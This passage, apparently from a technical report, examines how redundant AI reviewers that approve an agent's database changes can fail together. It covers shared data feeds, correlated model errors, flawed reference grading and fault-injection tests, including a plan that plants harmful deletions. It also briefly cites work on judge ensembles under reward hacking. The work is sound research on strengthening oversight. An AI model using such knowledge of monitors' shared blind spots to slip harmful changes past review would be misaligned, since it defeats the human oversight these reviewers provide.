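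Their simplest case is close to the running example. Two reviewers must both approve, and each queries its own interface, so the count is 2. If both interfaces query the same database, the count falls to 1. It can also be 1 for a larger panel, for example when a change needs three approvals out of five and one stale data source reaches three reviewers.

He and Yu prove that adding reviewers can't raise the count if the number of approvals required stays the same. Suppose any two approvals are enough, and one collector supplies data to both reviewers A and B. The company adds reviewers C, D and E, each with separate data. A and B can still approve a change on their own, and bad data from the collector can still mislead both, so the count stays at 1. New reviewers may even lower the count. If A and B had separate feeds and C shared A's, one bad feed could lead A and C to approve a change, and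 the count would drop from 2 to 1.

Adding a reviewer with a veto, by contrast, raises the number of approvals required. If A, B and C must all approve, and C's data doesn't come from the collector, a harmful change can get through only if a second fault also reaches C. The company in the running example requires every reviewer to approve, so a third reviewer with its own data would help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

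The second result is that an incomplete map can make the protection look better than it is, but never worse. Discovering more sharing can lower the count but cannot raise it, because any faults that already reached enough reviewers still reach them when a line is added to the map. The company should therefore act on a count of 1 and treat a count of 2 as provisional.

The exact count can take very long to compute for large panels, but a lower limit is quick to calculate. If no fault reaches more than r reviewers, s faults reach at most s × r of them. If a change needs m approvals, reaching that many reviewers therefore takes at least m/r faults, rounded up. For example, if a change needs four approvals and no fault reaches more than two reviewers, it takes at least two faults.

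The count also doesn't measure how likely a fault is, or whether the reviewers it reaches will be misled by it. A reviewer might notice, for example, that a reading is three hours old. Under certain assumptions, the count is a lower limit on the number of faults needed to get an unsafe change approved. The main assumptions are that every wrong approval traces back to a fault on the map, and that the map includes every real link.

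He and Yu report failure rates from a simulation with programmed faults. Each decision had three reviewers and required two approvals. When all three reviewers shared a faulty source, the rate of wrong approvals was 97.3% with the reviewers labeled as one model and 96.8% with them labeled as three different models. When each reviewer had its own source and only one source was faulty, the rate was 6.7% under both labelings.

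The simulated reviewers are little more than independent random draws with set probabilities. If a stale source misleads each of three reviewers 94% of the time, it misleads at least two of them 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 + 0.94³, or 99%, of the time. The simulation gave 99.6%, which confirms that the code follows the arithmetic but is not evidence about real models. The results also can't show that using different models is pointless, because this comparison left out any fault that models of one family would share.

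He and Yu have written 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results for them. In one task, the proposed action is to delete a copy of an orders database. A monitoring service wrongly shows the copy as idle, while network traffic records and the database's own transaction status both show people using it. Either would be a good second source for Reviewer B.

### Auditing clouds that keep their maps private

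A company that rents from two cloud providers can't trace dependencies inside either of them. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) presents INDaaS, a prototype that looks for shared components before they cause an outage. Zhai (2015) gives the fullest account in *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds*.

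Within a single provider, INDaaS collects most of the map automatically. It works out network routes from traffic, identifies each machine's hardware, and lists the packages that each program depends on. It then builds a fault tree and searches for minimal cut sets. On a generated data center layout with 4,176 devices, the exact search took more than 17 hours. A method that tries random combinations of failures found 92% of the minimal cut sets in an hour and a half.

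INDaaS can rank cut sets by size or by probability. In one of Zhai's examples, a system needs components 1 and 2, and its backup needs components 2 and 3. The components fail with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. Both systems are down if component 2 fails, or if 1 and 3 both fail:

0.2 + (0.1 × 0.3) − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 22.4%

Component 2 has failed in 89% of those cases, so both rankings put it first. But if it failed only 1% of the time, the pair would be the bigger risk at 3%, and engineers who ranked by size would start with the smaller risk. Ranking by size is still useful when nobody knows the probabilities, as is probably usual with AI reviewers.

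Zhai's trials were small, but they suggest how easily backups can end up sharing a component. On the network layout of a real data center, only 27 of the 190 ways to place two copies of a service in different racks avoided an unexpected shared component, so a random choice would have had a 14% chance of avoiding one. In a four-server cloud that Zhai's group built in its laboratory, the management software had put two "redundant" virtual machines on the same physical server. It chose at random among the least busy servers, and nobody had configured it to keep these two apart.

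INDaaS handles competing providers differently, because they won't show each other their inventories:

1. Each provider scrambles and encrypts the name of every component on its list, shuffles the list and passes it to the next provider.
2. The next provider encrypts every entry again, reshuffles and passes the list on, until every provider has encrypted every list.
3. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so a component that two providers share ends up as the same string on both lists. The providers count the matches without being able to read each other's entries.

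The score is the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across all the lists. Zhai tried this on four storage programs, treating each as a separate provider. Riak and MongoDB shared 51% of their combined software components, while MongoDB and CouchDB shared 14%.

A low score can be misleading. If two providers each list 1,000 components and share only a power switch, their score is 1/1,999, or 0.05%, but if the switch fails, both can go down. The method also identifies software by name and version number, so a bug in two versions of a library wouldn't count as shared. And a provider can look more independent by leaving components off its list. Zhai suggests that providers sign and keep the lists they submit so an inspector can check them later.

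Follow-up work has mostly dealt with speed and change. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) points out that an audit before deployment can't detect problems that later updates introduce. In *Check before You Change*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2020) present CloudCanary, which audits each update as it happens, and test it on records from production systems. Alborch, De Kerdrel and colleagues (2026) advance the cryptography in *Outsourced private set intersection for pairwise analytics*, which describes a way to count common items across many pairs of private lists while revealing only the total. They didn't design it for dependency audits, and a customer couldn't learn from a total which two providers to avoid combining.

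### Three searches from aviation

Aircraft engineers have long had to justify treating failures as independent, and they search for shared causes in three ways. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on safety assessments for large aircraft, defines them:

- Zonal safety analysis searches by location. Engineers take one zone of the aircraft at a time and ask how equipment installed close together could interfere, including through mistakes in installation or maintenance.
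- Particular risk analysis searches by outside event. Engineers take an event such as a bird strike, a burst tire or a fire, and trace everything it could damage.
- Common mode analysis searches by shared error. Engineers take failures that the safety assessment treats as independent and ask whether one mistake in specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance could cause them all.

A wiring diagram shows which parts are connected, but two unconnected cables may still run through the same hole, so shared locations need a separate search. Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014) warn in *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* that analyses based on schematics don't adequately cover physical installation, especially where space is tight.

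For the two database reviewers, a search by location might show that both feeds write to the same disk. A search by event could cover what an intruder with one administrator's password could reach. A search by shared error might show that both reviewers' instructions came from one policy document, which did not mention live orders.

Shared errors are the hardest to search for, because nothing has broken. Aviation authorities from Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada worked together on the problem from 2022 to 2025, and the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* describes the method they agreed on. Engineers start from a catastrophic failure and work down through a fault tree of errors, without probabilities. The tree includes supporting systems, such as electrical power and sources of critical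 data, if an error in them could contribute to the failure. Engineers will probably also need to work upward from shared resources to catch what the first pass missed.

The level of detail in a system diagram affects which errors engineers find. If they draw a flight control computer as a single box, they won't see that one error could disable both the normal mode and the function that switches to the backup mode. If they divide it into hundreds of pieces, each piece looks too simple to be wrong, and they miss errors in how the pieces interact.

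The engineers also record which mistakes each safeguard covers. Building a program with two different compilers (the tools that turn source code into a running program) protects against a bug in one compiler, but not against a mistake in the source code or the requirements. Likewise, using two models from different makers protects against a quirk of one model, but not against a gap in the policy they share. The Certification Management Team calls the assessment "inherently subjective", so two competent groups could draw different trees for the same aircraft.

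### What maps miss

Suppliers don't have to disclose what they depend on, and may not know. Zhai's prototype didn't collect data on power connections because widely available tools offered no systematic way to do so, yet one of Zhai's examples is a storm that cut the power to both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in Dublin. He and Yu recommend treating every unknown dependency as shared. This is safe, but it can push every count down to 1 when suppliers disclose little. The company could calculate the count with and without the unknown links, then question the suppliers whose answers would change the result.

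Model ancestry is harder to trace, because no configuration file lists the text a model learned from or the older models that helped to train it. The two models with almost identical mistakes in Kim and colleagues' data had no publicly stated connection. He and Yu leave such hidden links from training outside their method, and adding them wouldn't help much. If the map shows "common training text" as a fault that reaches every language model, every panel made up only of such models has a count of 1, and the count no longer separates good panels from bad ones. The company has to measure errors to find out how much a shared background matters.

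Provenance records, which log where each piece of data came from, can correct a map that doesn't match practice. He and Yu propose a controller that waits for the votes, works out from these records what each reviewer used, and blocks the change if the count is too low. If Feed 2 was down on Tuesday and Reviewer B read Feed 1 instead, the controller would detect the switch, which the original map would not show.

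The controller still depends on complete and accurate records. If Feed 2's records list the feed itself as the source of its readings and leave out the collector, the controller will find two sources where there is only one. An attacker who can edit the records could also invent separate sources. Signatures make this harder, but they prove only who wrote an entry, so it could still be incomplete. Stopping the collector and watching whether both feeds freeze would be a more direct check.

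Finally, a map is accurate only until the system changes. After any modification to a certified aircraft, the FAA expects at least a check of whether the existing safety assessment still applies. The company could likewise check its map whenever it changes a feed, a prompt or a login system. It has less control over changes made elsewhere. If Reviewer B's maker moves its model to the cloud provider that already hosts Reviewer A, the company's own records won't show the move, and the company may learn of it only if its contract requires the maker to announce it.

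## Measuring how often channels fail together

A dependency map shows which faults could defeat both reviewers, but not how often both approve the same harmful change. To find that out, the company has to record both verdicts on every harmful change and count how often both reviewers approved.

### Two hundred harmful changes

Suppose that over five years the agent proposed 200 harmful changes. Reviewer A missed 20 of them, Reviewer B missed 16, and both missed 10:

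| | B missed | B caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A caught | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

Reviewer A missed 10% of the 200 changes and reviewer B missed 8%. If their misses were independent, they would share misses on about 0.8% of the changes, or 1.6. They shared 10, a joint failure rate of 5%. Independent reviewers with these miss rates would share ten or more misses in about one log in 20 million. The two-channel formula gives an error correlation of 0.52.

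B caught only 10 of the 20 harmful changes that A missed. At its overall catch rate of 92%, it would have caught about 18.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the joint failure rate runs from about 2.4% to 9%. If the true rate were 2.4%, the company would see ten or more joint misses only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 9%, the company would see ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval for the share of A's misses that B also missed is much wider, from 27% to 73%, because A missed only 20 changes.

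Both intervals treat each harmful change as a separate trial. If the collector stalled one afternoon and the reviewers approved eight deletions before anyone noticed, those eight joint misses are closer to one event than to eight, and the intervals are too narrow. The company should record when and why each joint miss happened, and count episodes like this one as well as individual changes.

### Changes that both reviewers approved

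Nobody raises an alarm when both reviewers miss a harmful change, so these joint misses are the easiest to leave out of the log. If the company investigates only when A and B disagree, it will find the 16 harmful changes that only one of them caught. It would find the same 16 whether the number of harmful changes they both missed was zero or fifty.

The number of joint misses can't be calculated from the other three cells of the table without an assumption about how the errors overlap. Assuming independence gives 10 × 6 / 174, or about 0.3, when there were really ten. Gorbett and colleagues tried the Dawid-Skene method, a standard method that relies on such an assumption and estimates error rates from how often reviewers agree. On film reviews, its estimate was meant as an upper bound on the rate of shared errors, but it was below the measured rate for most pairs of models.

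The company therefore has to check approved changes against later events, such as restored backups, customer complaints and reports that stopped working. The count for recent months will be too low because some damage takes a long time to show. For example, if a table is used only for the annual accounts, nobody may miss it for eleven months.

Checking every approved change may be impractical, but a random sample of one in twenty has a 60% chance of containing none of the ten joint misses. The company would do better to check every approved deletion and a random sample of the other approved changes. If that sample is one in twenty, each miss found in it represents about twenty, so the estimate is unbiased but very uncertain.

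Blocked changes never run, so they have no outcome to check. Someone has to decide whether each would have been harmful, ideally by running it on a copy of the database. If the company assumes that every blocked change was harmful, false alarms count as catches, and both reviewers look better than they are.

Measuring joint failures also requires a rule for answers that the software can't read. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) studied 13 model judges in *ROPOLL* and report that a badly formatted answer scored zero on every quality. This happened to 33% of the smallest judge's answers on multilingual prompts, though the average across judges was 3.4% on that collection and 0.6% on another. Dropping such cases from the log could hide joint failures, because a very long request might garble both reviewers' answers.

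### How many demands a claim needs

Suppose the log contains n harmful changes and no joint misses. If the true joint failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the record hasn't ruled out with 95% confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 99.99% confidence it would be 9.2. A single joint miss raises the 95% limit to 4.7/n. The last column below assumes 40 harmful proposals a year, as in the example:

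| Claimed joint failure rate | Harmful changes needed, no joint miss | Needed, one joint miss | Years with no joint miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 75 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 75,000 |

Testing each reviewer separately can't show that they fail independently. If A catches all of 3,000 harmful changes and B catches all of another 3,000, each probably misses fewer than one in a thousand. Multiplying these limits puts the rate at which both miss the same change below one in a million, with 6,000 tests instead of three million, but only if their failures are independent. Without that assumption, the tests show only that the joint rate is probably below one in a thousand, and A's 3,000 tests would have been enough for that.

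### Mobileye's two perception systems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance technology, has used this multiplication to argue that it can validate self-driving cars with far less driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by its chief technology officer Amnon Shashua and two colleagues, makes the argument for a target of at most one dangerous perception error per billion hours. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, roughly as much as 3.3 million American drivers do in a year.

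They proposed instead to build three perception subsystems on different technologies, test each separately and take a majority vote. They didn't require full independence. They assumed that any two subsystems make the same type of error together at most c times as often as independence predicts. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p, and also wrongly reports one with probability p, the chance that the majority makes either error is at most:

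6cp²

With c near 1, each subsystem needs an error rate of about one in 100,000, so they concluded that on the order of 100,000 examples would be enough, instead of a billion.

They expected a small c because the sensors fail in different ways. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but cameras tend to miss real objects in fog, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. The faults in the reactor programs also pushed the output in opposite directions. Such differences are a better reason to expect a small c than different manufacturers are. However, this reasoning covers only the causes that somebody thought of, and it could leave out a shared one, such as a parked van that hides a child from both sensors.

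The factor c also makes the assumption look weaker than it is. For two channels that each fail with a small probability p, the correlation between their errors is about (c − 1)p. If each subsystem errs once in 100,000 hours, even a c of 10 requires a correlation below 0.0001.

Mobileye later described two channels, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar. MacSurfer's *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there’s a problem*, a copy of an Ars Technica article, explains the arithmetic. If each channel has an error less than once in 30,000 hours, the pair should have one less than once in 30,000 × 30,000, or about a billion, hours. (Strictly, this is how often both would err within the same hour. Short errors would also have to overlap, so the figure is cautious if the channels are independent.)

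Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that the channels would fail independently. "Someone will have to demonstrate they are true in practice," he said of the assumptions. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid objected that the software combining the channels adds its own errors, which testing each channel separately would not find.

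Mobileye's undated web page *True Redundancy* still puts the validation needed at tens of thousands of hours per channel, compared with hundreds of millions of hours for a system that merges its sensor data early. Another Mobileye page gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, with no factor c.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, worked out what a small correlation does to this saving. When two channels have the same small failure rate p, the two-channel formula is close to:

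joint failure rate ≈ rp + p²

At Mobileye's p of one in 30,000, a correlation r of 0.01 makes the first term 300 times the second. The pair then fails about once in three million hours instead of once in 900 million. For any p, a correlation of 0.01 limits the reliability gain from the second channel to a factor of about 100.

They also estimated that, on their most favorable assumptions, showing directly that a car's perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labeled video frames, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million frames, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

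Mobileye could try to prove that the correlation between its channels' failures is low enough, but that takes about as much data as testing the whole system. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N observations has a standard error of about 1/√N. Redundancy gives its full benefit only if the correlation is no larger than about p, the probability that a single channel fails, so N has to be at least a few times 1/p². For Mobileye's channels, 1/p² is 900 million hours.

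A smaller joint test would still be worthwhile because it could refute independence. Suppose both channels process the same 300,000 recorded hours and each makes ten errors. If the channels were independent, we would expect 0.0003 shared errors, so even one would be strong evidence of a shared cause. If there are none, we can conclude only that the other channel probably shares fewer than 26% of the camera channel's errors. To lower that limit to 1%, Mobileye would need about 300 camera errors, or nine million hours. The precision depends on the number of errors, so more reliable channels need more hours of testing.

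Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between small image-recognition networks. Two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71, and changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate sets of letters lowered the correlation to 0.58. For networks trained on separate data, the correlation was still about 0.25 to 0.28 among the images they were least sure about. Special training could push the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Showing networks the same three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a rough stand-in for different sensors, reduced correlation more efficiently, though not enough to realize the saving. These were toy tasks, and real cameras and radar differ much more than two views of a digit. The results show that separate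 development is no reason to assume a correlation near zero, but they don't show that Mobileye's channels are highly correlated.

### When all 67 models are wrong

Miss rates and error correlations determine the joint failure rate exactly for two reviewers, but not for three or more, as the example of three reviewers and two coins showed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the same point and measures how much it matters for current models.

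Chen gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2% of the total (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Chen also estimated this rate from how often each pair of models failed together, and got 2.3%, less than half the actual rate. For this estimate, Chen assumed that a hidden, normally distributed score lies behind each right or wrong answer, and set the correlations between scores to match the pairwise failures.

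Part of the gap may come from the calculation. The estimated correlations were not quite consistent with each other, and making them consistent lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74, which lowered the prediction somewhat. An earlier version of Chen's analysis mistakenly used the ordinary correlation between columns of ones and zeros instead of the correlation between hidden scores. That mistake would have reduced the prediction to 0.16% and made the gap look 32-fold.

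Chen's explanation for the remaining gap is a small group of problems that defeat every model. If these make up a share q of all problems, and the models otherwise err independently with probability a, the earlier formula for a shared cause extends to m models. They are all wrong on:

q + (1 − q)aᵐ

With q at 5% and a at 20%, two models are both wrong on 8.8% of problems and five are all wrong on 5.03%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%, whereas in the normal model the predicted rate keeps falling toward zero. In Chen's data, the predictions of a simpler version of the normal model, with one average correlation, were accurate for pairs but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67 models together.

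Multiple-choice tests can also make joint failure look rarer than it is, because with four options some model in a large group will probably pick the right one by luck. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, 52 models were never all wrong. Chen then removed the options from the same set of questions and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions for which every model gave a usable answer.

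Chance can similarly make the database reviewers look better than they are. A reviewer that blocked half of all changes at random would halve the joint failure rate without evaluating any of them. The company therefore has to record how many harmless changes each reviewer blocks, as well as how many harmful changes both miss. If it adds a third reviewer, it should also count the harmful changes that all three miss, because the three pairwise correlations don't determine that number.

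### Contradictions as evidence

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that agrees that 61 is less than 72, and also that it is greater, must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on the rate of shared errors.

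Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check gives a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, each model's answers are consistent with each other but wrong on both claims.

The check finds more shared errors when models contradict themselves more often. Across four datasets, it found 71% to 98% of the errors shared by the models' written verdicts. But the models tended to answer yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. A model trained to be consistent may contradict itself so rarely that the check finds almost nothing, even if it shares many errors with another model.

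The company could ask each reviewer in one request whether the orders table is in use, and in another whether it is idle. If both reviewers answer yes to both questions, neither can be trusted on that question. But if the collector has stalled, both will answer consistently that the table is idle, and the check will not detect the stall.

Without knowing the right answers, a company can't set a useful upper limit on shared errors. If two models both accept the first claim in a pair and reject the second, they are both right if the first is true and both wrong if the second is true, and their answers don't show which. The only guaranteed upper limit is the share of pairs on which both models accept a common claim. For written verdicts, this limit was typically 71% to 94%, while the actual rate of shared errors was 2% to 33%. A company needs an upper limit to show that its reviewers rarely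 fail together, so a low count of contradictions won't help.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to flag likely shared errors among claims that two models' probes both accepted. Of the 10% of claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. Such a classifier could greatly reduce the work of checking approved changes. But it needs labeled examples and access to the models' internal activity, and a company that rents its reviewer models is unlikely to have that access. It also did much worse on datasets it had not trained on.

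The data also show why a company should measure its own pair of reviewers instead of relying on averages. The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, while pairing models from different families barely changed it. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in cross-family pairs, which might have hidden a benefit, but leaving them out made little difference. One type of probe then showed no gain from cross-family pairing, and the other showed a gain of about one percentage point that was no longer statistically clear among models of similar size.

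### What judges' scores can't reveal

When reviewers give scores instead of verdicts, the pattern of scores can't expose an error they all share, as Afrin and Shihab prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each reviewer's score is the answer's true quality plus that reviewer's error. Adding any amount h to the true quality and subtracting h from every reviewer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If three reviewers each give an answer 8 points, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with all three reviewers 3 points too generous. The amount h can differ from answer to answer, so collecting more scores doesn't help.

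Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share. Let s be the variance of the shared error and u the variance of each judge's own error, and assume that these errors are independent. For a panel of k judges:

variance of the panel's average error = s + u/k

average disagreement = u(k − 1)/k

The shared error does not appear in the second formula. A panel of four judges with u = 4 and no shared error (s = 0) has a disagreement of 3, and the variance of its average error is 1. Another panel of four, with u = 0.4 and s = 4, has a disagreement of only 0.3. The variance of its average error is 4.1, so a company that chose the panel with less disagreement would get the worse one.

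To separate shared error from quality, the company needs either outside information, such as the result of running a change on a copy of the database, or a justified assumption about how the judges err.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Outside information used as a reference can also be wrong, and the effect depends on whether its errors are related to the reviewers' errors. Afrin and Shihab show that unrelated errors in the reference make judges look more alike. If the reference puts an answer's quality 2 points too low, every judge appears 2 points more generous than it is. If the errors of two judges and the reference are all independent, each with a variance of 1, the judges' measured errors have a correlation of 0.5, all of it due to the reference.

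A reference written by a model related to the reviewers can instead make joint failures look rarer than they are, because any errors the model shares with the reviewers disappear from the count. Suppose the company in the running example has a third model decide which of the 200 changes were harmful. It recognizes every change that A or B caught, but wrongly labels seven of their ten joint misses harmless. The log then has 193 harmful changes and three joint misses. The measured joint failure rate drops from 5% to 1.6%, and the error correlation drops from 0.52 to 0.23. Both reviewers also look more accurate than they are.

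Chen's free-response science questions show how much grading can affect the measured rate of joint failure. Five models graded the answers, and none graded its own answers. By majority vote of the graders, all 18 models were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions. The count rose to 19 if an answer had to satisfy every grader, and fell to 3 if one grader's approval was enough. The same answers therefore give a joint failure rate between 4% and 24%, depending on the grading rule.

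If the reviewers give numerical scores, the company can measure A's errors against one reference and B's against another. If the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the reviewers' errors, they cancel out of the covariance on average, leaving only what A and B share. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge, over two closely related language models. When they compared two reference models from different families, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

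For database changes, one reference answer could come from running each change on a copy of the database, and the other from an engineer who reads the full command. The engineer would have to judge the change before seeing either reviewer's verdict, or their answer could repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

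## Causing shared faults on purpose

Shared faults are rare, so a company that waits for them to happen learns slowly. Suppose the collector program behind both monitoring feeds is stalled 0.5% of the time. With 40 harmful proposals a year, one would arrive during a stall about once every five years, so the company would need about fifty years to see how its reviewers handle ten. It could instead stall the collector deliberately, which engineers call fault injection, and submit ten harmful proposals in an afternoon.

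Such a test measures how often both reviewers approve a harmful change while the collector is stalled, but not how often the collector is stalled. Maintenance records can supply the second figure, and multiplying the two gives the rate of joint failures from this cause. If the collector is stalled on 0.5% of demands and both reviewers approve nine of the ten changes, stalls alone cause joint misses on 0.45% of demands. That is almost as many as two independent reviewers with error rates of 10% and 5% would produce.

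### Google's simulated earthquake

Google has deliberately caused failures in its own systems since 2006, when its engineers founded the Disaster Recovery Testing program, or DiRT, according to *Google DiRT*. Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes an exercise that simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The testers took down a data center in the area and disconnected the headquarters campus.

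Several backups turned out to depend on what the "earthquake" had removed:

- Some teams moved their services from the data center to their own workstations, but these were on the disconnected campus.
- The data center outage made login systems fail in unexpected ways, which locked most teams out of their workstations.
- Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over emergency alerts, but redirecting the alerts required a system that the outage had affected.
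- The system for approving internal requests switched to its backup successfully, but all the critical approvers were in Mountain View. They were also the only people who could appoint other approvers.

Testing the whole process showed that the approvals system's backup still depended on people in one place. A map of the machines alone would have made the system look safe.

Fixing one fault can also expose the next. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40 callers.

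### Corrupting three traffic light controllers

Switching something off is the simplest fault to inject, but a channel that copes with silence may still accept wrong data, as AWS's support site did in October 2025. Testers can therefore also corrupt what a program is working with. Voas, Ghosh and colleagues (1997), in *Reducing Uncertainty About Common-Mode Failures*, did this to three student-written programs that controlled the traffic lights at one intersection. They wanted to know whether unrelated faults in different programs could produce the same wrong output:

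1. They ran all three programs on the same random sensor readings and stored the outputs.
2. They ran each program again on the same readings while corrupting its internal values at one statement after another, and kept every output that changed.
3. For each set of readings, they compared the changed outputs. If two programs gave the same wrong output, they counted a potential common-mode failure.

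| Programs | Potential common-mode failures |
|---|---|
| A and B | 156 |
| A and C | 631 |
| B and C | 143 |
| A, B and C | 101 |

Programs A and C had by far the most potential failures in common, largely because they set their starting values in similar ways. Comparing the programs as a whole would not have identified this pair, because A and B had the most similar code and C differed considerably from both.

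The counts aren't failure rates, because they depend on how many readings and corruptions the researchers tried, and because nobody knows how closely the corruptions resemble real mistakes. The students had probably talked to each other, and the researchers had not checked the results by hand. The method is better for finding weak spots than for estimating how often two programs will fail together.

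Voas and Lora Kassab simulated errors in the specification to find which parts, if slightly wrong, would make several versions fail identically. The company could similarly test the policy document that both reviewers follow by removing one rule at a time from a test copy, or making it vague, and seeing which deletions both reviewers then approve.

### Moving live traffic onto the backup

A backup may pass every small test and still fail under full load. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook tested for this. Several times a week, at busy and quiet hours, Facebook moved live traffic out of one data center and into the others. Once a quarter, it isolated one or more data centers completely.

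Facebook's first tests of moving user traffic out of a data center took more than ten hours, with many interruptions as engineers discovered dependencies. Later, it could move all the traffic in less than 40 minutes. In one test, engineers restored web traffic before restoring a service that nobody knew it depended on. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and continued for more than five hours, until someone restored the service. Veeraraghavan and colleagues found such tests a more accurate check on dependencies than analyzing logs.

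The return to normal needs testing too. After one network fault, Facebook's storage system copied data at more than ten times its usual rate to catch up. This filled the network and delayed other services.

Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, missed a shared dependency because it had tested only parts of its redundancy. Three data centers in Oregon ran the systems that customers use to change their settings. According to *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023), engineers had shut down two of the data centers, separately and together, and the redundant systems in the third, but never that whole building. When it lost power on 2 November 2023, they discovered that some supposedly redundant services needed two programs that ran only there.

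Cloudflare then switched some services to its recovery sites in Europe, but customers' failed requests arrived all at once and overwhelmed those services. Engineers had to limit the number of requests. The building's backup batteries were supposed to carry the load for about ten minutes, but Prince reports that they started to fail after four.

Cloudflare spent the following months removing dependencies and adding capacity, and in February 2024 it tested the loss of the data center. The test exposed a flaw in how the Oregon sites delivered logs, but a backup in Amsterdam took over and customers noticed nothing. On 26 March the building lost power again. *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024) reports that customers could change their settings again within seven minutes, compared with at least six hours in November. The repairs contributed to this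 improvement, so it can't all be credited to the test. Analytics, which still depended on the building, failed as expected.

Even a full switchover test covers only the loss it simulates. Facebook's tests left some data centers running to take over the traffic, but its 2021 outage cut off every data center at once.

For the database reviewers, a full-load test would mean shutting down one of Reviewer A's two servers during the busiest part of the day. The test also has to last long enough for a backlog to become noticeable. If the remaining server falls behind by 12 changes an hour, only two are waiting after ten minutes, but 96 are waiting after eight hours.

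### False threats in real luggage

Airports test baggage screeners by planting fake threats in their ordinary work. A technique called threat image projection adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was planted.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport aimed to plant an image in 2.9% of bags. It also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to find the real items, with the odds rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their detection rate for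 planted images.

A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some images are harder than others. Reliability is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. If an airport multiplies the number of images per screener by k, a reliability of r becomes:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Raising it to 0.9 would have taken nearly four times as many. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images per screener, because most screeners were finding nearly all of them and their scores hardly differed.

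These data describe screeners one at a time, so they don't show whether two screeners would miss the same bomb. To measure joint failure, the company has to send every planted change to both reviewers.

### A test plan for the two reviewers

A planted change should look like any other proposal from the agent and pass through the same formatting program. It must not be able to take effect, even if everyone approves it. The program that executes approved changes could discard any that appear on a confidential list of planted changes, and planted changes could be assigned a database account that has no permission to alter anything. The company should first test both safeguards with a harmless change, such as a request to create an empty table.

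Testers write down the expected response before each test, so that nobody can reinterpret a bad result afterwards. Unless the table says otherwise, they plant a deletion of the orders table while the fault is present:

| Shared dependency | Fault introduced | Expected response | What testers record | Result that refutes independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector program | Readings freeze for 20 minutes | Both reviewers refuse to rely on old data | Age of each reviewer's data; who noticed, and when; whether anyone blocked the deletion | Both reviewers approve |
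| Collector program | The busy orders table appears idle, with current timestamps | At least one reviewer checks another source and blocks the deletion | Sources each reviewer checked; who noticed, and when; whether anyone blocked it | Both reviewers approve |
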